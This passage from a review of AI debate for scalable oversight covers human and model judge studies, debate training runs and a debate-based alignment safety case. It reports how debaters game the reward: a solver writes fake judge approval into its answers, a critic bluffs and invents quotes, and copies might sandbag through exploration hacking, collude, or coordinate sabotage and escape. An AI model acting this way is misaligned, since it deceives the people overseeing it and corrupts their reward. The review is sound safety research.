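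The 507 participants were divided among five conditions. The percentages below are for answers given just after the debate or consultancy, before any group discussion.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a group discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
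| Debate, with a discussion with two models to follow | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% in the first row, which is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but comes from 92 people. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised this group's score. The final score of 53 right answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing, which would land at least that far from the expected 46, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

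The way people changed their minds is better evidence that debate helped. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). After a consultancy, people switched at about the same rate whether they had been wrong (41%) or right (44%), as one would expect when the consultant is right half the time.

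The participants in the last two rows of the table also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion began. Their scores rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither rise was significant by itself. Combining them with the first group gives 157 right answers out of 324 before the debates and 190 afterwards, an increase from 48% to 59%. That increase is clearly more than chance would produce, and ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the first group's sixteen. The first group may have gained more partly because it happened to start so low.

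The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions has much less support. In this test, 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another. They scored 58.4%, which didn't differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). The researchers infer that the benefit transfers from the closeness of this score to the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the two scores runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and none. The questions also differed before and after the debate, so the 8-point rise may reflect easier questions.

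People's starting beliefs still made a large difference. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who began with the true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the false one. The second group's larger gain counts against the idea that people simply ignore arguments they disagree with. However, that group was still wrong more often than right after every kind of debate and discussion in the experiment. If a developer used its verdicts as a reward, the model would get more reward for supporting the misconception than for correcting it.

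Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, the largest increase in any single-judge condition, but didn't improve accuracy. After debates, confidence was a better indicator of whether an answer was right. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, about 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the stories. However, raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the answers.

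### Model judges with real and assigned beliefs

The same experiment used models as judges, with mixed results. The first table shows judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
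| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers and had little room to improve, and all the larger ones finished well above the human participants. The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with models, which didn't, but a fairer reading is that debate adds little when the judge already knows the facts, and that it can persuade a weak judge to abandon them.

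To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. It's hard to draw conclusions about belief from these figures, because the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges human-like personas and beliefs, and those judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

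The smaller models often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments more than to their content. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 27% of the time when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83% and 42%. Irving and colleagues proposed swapping the order to test whether a debate tracks the truth, and these judges fail that test badly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, order made no significant difference.

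### Adding more judges

Several judges might be more reliable than one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the first measurements of juries, which theorists had recommended as a defence against judge hacking. The researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 juries of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each jury would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy that people reached.

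The researchers formed the groups from answers they had already collected, and the participants never voted, so the 65.3% isn't a separate confirmation that debate works. It is also close to the expected result if each person is right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, since a majority of three would then be right about 63% of the time. Weighting by confidence changed the result in only two more groups out of 72.

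Shared errors remained a problem. With weighted voting, groups in which most members started with the true belief reached 86%, while groups in which most started with the false belief reached 44%.

Discussing the question did not clearly improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, groups of two to four discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. Discussion with two models, each assigned one side of the question, raised human accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

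Panels of copies did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The researchers assigned false beliefs to about half the judges, so scores near 50% are expected. When the copies could keep their own answers, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. Copies that started with the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those that started with the false belief adopted the correct one 18% of the time. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

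Panels of different models behaved differently. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. The researchers had also given each judge a different persona, so the improvement could come from the mix of models, the mix of personas or both. They didn't test voting among diverse judges, although voting had worked better than discussion for people and the theory of juries depends on judges making different mistakes.

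## Training a model with debate verdicts as its reward

In most of the tests described so far, the judge's mistakes didn't change how the debaters argued. When verdicts are used as rewards, the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins more verdicts, which can include exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of wrong solutions that claim to have been independently checked, and 20% of other wrong solutions. If 1 in 100 wrong solutions includes this claim in a test, the judge will accept 20.6% of wrong solutions overall. Training rewards the claim, and once every wrong solution includes it, the judge accepts 80% of them.

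### Honesty that comes and goes

Irving and colleagues hoped that training would be stable near an equilibrium, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle there. They described a cycle that could occur, in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because neither is lying anymore. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by keeping a pool of earlier versions as opponents, so that a debater still has to beat liars. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions managed without one.

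Later theory helps only a little. Lechner and colleagues describe two papers, from 2024 and 2025, that treat debate as a game the same debaters play repeatedly. If the debaters follow the strategies in these papers, their play averages out to an equilibrium over time. But it can still cycle from round to round. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each a third of the time, yet anyone who notices the pattern can win every round. Developers release one version of a model, and it could come from a point in the cycle when the model is dishonest. Both papers also assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct.

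Irving and colleagues responded to the worry that debate trains models to deceive by arguing that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whatever gives the reward. A fair test therefore compares a model trained through debate with one trained on the same judge's verdicts without an opponent.

### First attempts to train debaters

The first attempts used the hidden stories. Anthropic (2023) described a research programme in which copies of one model argue over questions with two possible answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training in that project did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but that its own training did. Both projects assigned sides, so debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The projects could therefore measure whether training helped the judge, but not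 whether it taught a model to give better answers.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, which theorists had designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. The tasks involved long texts and had answers that a program could check. Guan and Hou took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported a problem with the incentives.

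### Choosing the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the results of training. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That version took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker model then read the exchanges and judged how likely each solution was to be right.

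Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and choosing the best of several samples has a similar effect. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best and n random draws compete, the chance that the solution with rank r wins is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Arcadia Alignment did the same for critiques, favouring those that hurt a solution most. It could then vary the selection pressure on solutions and critiques separately and measure how often the selected solution was right.

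On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on the programs and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

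However, picking stronger critiques barely changed accuracy. An ordinary critique produced nearly all of the improvement, which counts against the idea that the critic has to improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider this conclusive, because the main experiment used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as the selection grew stricter. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so a critic would sometimes announce a flaw, realise it wasn't one and try another. By the time it found a real flaw, the judge had reason to doubt the critic.

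Selection also works on one question at a time. A model in training would benefit greatly from a phrase that impresses the judge on every question, because it could learn the phrase once and keep using it. Choosing among 50 solutions to a single problem can't show this kind of learning.

### One model in both roles

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the debaters, starting from a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. They used competition mathematics problems and held out half for testing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

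In the main version, one round of training works like this:

1. The model, as Alice, reads a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as Bob and criticises the solution.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
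5. About half of each batch trains the model to play Alice and half trains it to play Bob, and both halves change the same weights.

Both players can reason at length in private, but the judge and the opponent see only what they finally write. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results, not to reward Alice or Bob. For comparison, they trained the same model without Bob, and again with the true answers as the reward.

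Averaging the votes reduces noise and can also discourage a losing debater from gambling. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that such a debater may gamble if only winning counts, and had suggested graded scores as a remedy. Suppose Alice can make a careful argument that always gets three of the eight votes, or a wild one that gets all eight 30% of the time and none otherwise. If the majority decided, the careful argument would always lose and the wild one would win 30% of the time. With averaged votes, the careful argument scores 0.375 and the wild one averages 0.30.

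### Telling a good judge from a generous one

A rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that the judge is letting more mistakes through. Kenton and colleagues separated the two with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

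Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Later in training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.93 while the MCC has fallen to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of fall in the MCC during training.

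### Two points, or 45% of the gap

Without Bob, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on the test problems peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at a slightly higher peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.63% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.74% |
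| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers shows roughly how well the model could do with a judge who was never wrong. Debate recovered this much of the difference:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The improvement is about two more correct answers per hundred, which is less impressive than the percentage sounds. The percentage is also less precise than it looks, because the top figure comes from a single training run. If that peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its stated range, the same two points would close 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

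The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more. Kenton and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to do open-ended research would see the reward rising and have no way to know that accuracy had started to fall, so a method whose accuracy levels off is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

### How Alice won when nobody objected

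Without an opponent, Alice learned to write the judge's verdict into her own solutions, adding remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, who took no part in this version. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

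In one problem from late in training, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, and that letter 9 always comes next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch too, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, which makes 704 in all.

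Alice followed her answer with a stream of invented approval, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated her reasoning step by step and accepted it.

Alice didn't develop these habits when Bob was present, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she gave a minimum value for an expression that depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real root at that value, so the expression could never reach her minimum. The judge ruled against her.

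Two simpler remedies that didn't use an opponent failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

Tricks that work on the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Arcadia Alignment's selection method would miss this type of learning.

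It may also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about the critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that Bob has to train along with Alice. In a post about the study, they suggest that a model optimized hard enough will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, which here includes the fixed critic. Such a critic might be good enough when Alice gets only ten draws, but fail over a whole training run.

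### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on the players. Hacking began sooner than with the normal judge, and debate with a single critique was much less robust.

Letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for much of this. The judge stayed reliable longest when it saw the solution, a critique and a rebuttal. It became unreliable sooner without the rebuttal, and soonest with the solution alone. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a single critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

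*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that rebuttals didn't help with untrained debaters, but left open whether they would help in training. These results suggest that a reply becomes useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't catch it alone. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely told the weakened judge that she had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters in her replies and accused Bob in return. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but admit that they hadn't hoped for debaters who behaved like this.

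### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, Alice's prompt called for a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. At first she followed it, though she sometimes gave herself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. As training went on, she solved the problems correctly instead, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that getting the right answer was an easier way to win.

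This also happened without Bob, so the judge's reward was enough to override the prompt. As before, Bob kept the judge reliable for longer. When both players had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob continued to invent errors that the judge believed.

Kenton and colleagues describe the test as mild. The effect of a sentence in a prompt is much easier to train away than a habit of deception learned in earlier training, and they left the second case for later.

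The reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. Bob's usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely did and behaved just like a Bob whose prompt told him to attack. With either prompt, he pointed out steps Alice had skipped and complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. Developers who want an honest critic will have to reward honesty, because asking for it in the prompt had no lasting effect here.

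### Checking for cycles

The win rate between Alice and Bob can stay steady while both improve or change tactics at the same pace. To test whether they were still learning, Kenton and colleagues saved versions of the model throughout training and had each one debate opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later.

If Alice is improving, a later Alice should do better than an earlier one against the same Bob. This held for roughly the first 40% of training and then became inconsistent. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared.

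The opponents came from points only 5% of the training run away, so the check could miss a slower loss of skill, such as a late Bob who no longer recognised a trick that the earliest Alice had used. It also covers only one task and one training method. Still, the result is encouraging, and it is the most direct evidence so far on the 2018 worry.

### Stopping the critic from winning everything

All these results depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more, and accuracy then collapsed. In the main runs, Bob could write 50, 100 or 150 words and lost some of his reward for going over. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains them.

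Bob has a natural advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he attacks it, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. The damage comes from what his victories do to her reward. Alice learns to be right only if being right pays:

advantage of a correct solution = P(approve | correct) − P(approve | wrong)

If the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, a correct solution earns 0.60 more reward on average. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject nearly every solution, so that it approves 2% of correct ones and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.01, and random variation in the votes will hide most of it.

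The limit prevents this, but it also favours flaws that are easy to state, and the faults that most need a critic may take longer to explain. A critic could explain Bun's pipe bug in 100 words, but perhaps not a fault that depended on how six files worked together. With 150 words, Bob already used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

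Bob bluffed even within the limit. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as he can regardless of the truth. They accept that he may lie, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. They also admit that he fell short of this ideal by writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. But Alice and Bob share the same weights, so the model that answers as Alice keeps what it learned by bluffing as Bob, even though developers discard his text.

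A separate experiment suggests that Bob knew more about which solutions were correct than he could convey to the judge. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to label solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right label. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its vote too rarely. A critic needs to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions at test time, but this Bob could have met that condition and still struggled to convince the judge.

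### A critic that hacked the judge while answers improved

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a different result, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Wells and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and true answers as an upper comparison. The share of correct solutions rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless critiques, so hacking got worse during training.

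These findings can both be true, because a correct solution can keep its advantage even when the judge is doing badly. Suppose a harsh critic brings the judge's approval down to 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn 0.25 more on average than wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. Such a critic slows learning, but it is less dangerous than a solver that gets wrong solutions accepted, because training then teaches the solver to give wrong answers that the judge approves.

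Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models and the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of their easier problems and judge and criticise solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially created room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the weights.

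Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The word limit may matter just as much, because the Google DeepMind runs without one also ended with a critic that had learned to beat the judge. Wells and colleagues emphasise that answers improved, while Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the judge stayed reliable.

### A model as judge, and mathematics as the task

Competition mathematics suits debate unusually well because an answer is right or wrong, and a critic can often point to a single line where the solution fails. When a task involves values or has no definite answer, Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones. They hope to test debate on such tasks by using a stronger model in place of the answer key.

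The scoring may also have made the judge's job harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of her reasoning. Even when Bob exposed a bad step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. This removes part of debate's appeal, which is that checking one disputed step should take less skill than doing the whole task.

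No person judged any of these debates. The judge and the debaters were related models with similar training, and a person supervising a much more capable model might fail in other ways. For example, a person might not be swayed by Bob's capital letters but might be misled by something that wouldn't affect Gemini. Tests without training show how much the type of judge can matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading a debate, while weaker model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes became less accurate.

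People are also too slow for this kind of training, which needs eight verdicts on every attempt. In their post, Kenton and colleagues expect future developers to use the current generation of models to judge the next. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something went wrong. In the 2018 proposal, the reward came from a person's verdicts, even if a reward model stood in for the person in most debates. In the setup Kenton and colleagues expect, people would influence the reward only through the rules and the audits.

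Debate training also took longer to reach peak performance, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. Using separate weights for Alice and Bob would stop the two roles from interfering with each other, but it would double the memory needed and lose the close match in ability that comes from debating a copy.

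## The 2025 safety case, from accurate labels to a trustworthy model

Debate can give a model more accurate labels to learn from, but a model that does well in training might still behave badly later, so its developer also has to decide whether it is safe to use. Engineers in safety-critical industries justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. By 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for its most capable future models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to writing similar documents.

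*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what such an argument could look like for a model trained through debate. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

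### An agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI company that uses a model to do AI research. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. An agent works there for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises them but can't run code, and would need its own similar safety case. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, such as faked data or a bug hidden in the code.

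Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Further training while the company uses the model keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

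Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so nobody has to establish what the model is aiming for. They see this as an advantage, because "scheming" is harder to define than an error rate. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, but the argument would work with any protocol that makes honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power.

### Why single errors have to be cheap

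Debate training would limit how often the model is wrong, but not how much harm each error does. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors would get past the judge, so they assume that every error has the worst possible outcome. Safety then depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to cause harm. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them, about ten, are bad. If sabotaging a paper without being caught takes 50 bad actions, the agent will almost certainly fall short. If one is enough, the same error rate offers very little protection.

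Retraining also works only when errors are cheap. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developers update the model every k steps, so a new bad habit can do up to k steps of damage before training corrects it. Building on Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned model, would grow no faster than

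ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss that any one decision can cause. The first term is the loss from correcting problems late. Averaged over all T decisions, it shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second term comes from the errors that remain at equilibrium, and its average stays at ρε′ however long training continues. If the worst decision wastes an hour of work and ε′ is 0.1%, this average is 3.6 seconds per decision. A low average is not reassuring when a single decision could be catastrophic.

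The error rate also has to stay low within each run. Across a thousand runs of 10,000 actions each, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions, enough to fill an entire run. Retraining won't prevent this if the judge doesn't recognise the actions as bad. The agent could also spread sabotage over months, using statements that are misleading but not false.

One of the authors agreed, in the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part. The agent might persuade people to relax the rules, or interfere with its own retraining. The authors hope to extend the argument to riskier settings, for example by using debate to evaluate actions before the agent takes them, but they are far from confident that this will work.

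*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for mostly trying to justify a finished system at deployment. In established industries, a safety case guides how engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it includes training during use. But it takes the design of the datacentre as given, and it examines in detail only one of the three threats it identifies. The other two, malicious code and the agent's escape, would need separate arguments.

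### Whether training has tried the winning moves

Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Developers can see when rewards stop rising, but that may happen before convergence if a debater has never tried a better strategy.

Buhl and colleagues are most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Suppose Bob knows that the library in the Bun case closes its pipe late. If he mentions this in one debate out of a thousand, he wins that debate, and training makes him more likely to mention it again. If he never mentions it, training can't reinforce it, and his results level off just as they would if he had no better argument.

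The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed while training Bob further, to see whether her reward falls, and sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much a debater should be able to discover. They also expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside the model. They believe exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but admit this is mostly a hunch.

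The plateau in Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs is therefore ambiguous. The debaters could have been near an equilibrium, or could have stopped finding new strategies.

A commenter on the UK AISI post argued that guaranteeing complete exploration would be almost as hard as alignment itself. For example, a model might know a password that people could easily check but that trial and error would never find. To guarantee complete exploration, developers would need a way to make the model reveal the password and anything else it knew that people could verify. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would leave developers unsure when to stop.

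This is a strong objection to using debate as a worst-case guarantee. A weaker guarantee might still be useful for models that aren't far beyond human ability, which are the models Buhl and colleagues consider. The commenter also thought debate could help at some levels of capability.

### What the human input has to be good enough for

The developers can't check most of the model's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M, in which a judge would rule on every path through the tree of possible arguments. Running M would be wildly impractical. For the safety case, the developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even if the probabilities it uses change slightly.

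M could fail even with a careful judge. A researcher may know from experience that a plan won't work without being able to prove it step by step, and Buhl and colleagues think such cases could be common in AI research. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover-estimator debate wouldn't, so Buhl and colleagues hope to combine the two methods.

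The judge's systematic errors are another problem. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but good results in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error needs to be. In the 2026 experiment on false beliefs, most people who started with a misconception were still wrong after a debate. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to be less biased there.

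People couldn't judge every debate, so a model would imitate their verdicts. This adds the assumption that the model imitates them faithfully. It might instead misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

Another commenter worried that debaters would lead judges to questions that no person had considered. People handle unfamiliar questions through slow philosophical reasoning, and they are hard to talk out of a mistake once they have accepted it. One of the paper's authors replied that a protocol could report uncertainty when a question strayed too far from those that people answer reliably. For example, someone who knows only Newtonian physics can still know the range of speeds at which experiments have confirmed it. The commenter doubted that anyone could mark the limits of human judgement so clearly. The author accepted that this approach would restrict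 the system's uses, which could be a disadvantage if competitors didn't do the same.

### What two copies may miss or keep quiet about

Alice and Bob have the same weights, so Bob is likely to share a false belief that Alice picked up in training. Suppose Alice is wrong on 10% of questions. If Bob overlooks 30% of her errors, 3% of her answers are wrong and unchallenged. If he overlooks 70% because he shares her blind spots, the figure is 7%. The judge could not tell these situations apart.

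In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the mistakes of different models are. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An existing measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

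If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5. κ would be 0 if their errors were unrelated and 1 if they always erred on the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models favoured and how confident they were.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% to 41%). They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

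These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues tested neither debate nor copies of one model. We can still reasonably expect copies to share more errors than models from different companies do. A different prompt can help, as when one Claude instance found the pipe bug in code that another had written. Another company's model might help more as the critic, but this benefit would shrink if models' mistakes keep becoming more similar.

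Copies might also cooperate without communicating. Each might reason that the other will make the same choice it does, and so keep quiet about the other's lies. This would not lower their combined reward, which is fixed because the debate is zero-sum. But whenever Bob does expose a lie, he wins that debate and training reinforces what he did, so the silence can last only if he almost never tries exposing one.

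A commenter on the sketch compared the debaters to prisoners whose guards make them play a game, and who might prefer to cooperate and escape. An author replied that such cooperation would be exploration hacking, because a debater that ignores a flaw gives up a reward. This answers the objection in principle, but it relies on an exploration guarantee that nobody has yet.

Runs of the agent could coordinate in the same way. Because they share the same weights, every run might arrive at the same plan and add one harmless-looking piece to it. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't rule this out, since it removes files and messages but leaves the weights unchanged. Buhl and colleagues list this kind of coordination as a way their argument could fail.

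Shared blind spots also weaken the final check on the agent's paper. The developers train a version of the model as a checker, run several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of passing five. But the results aren't independent if every copy misses the same flaw, and extra debates then won't catch it.

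### When the judge falls behind

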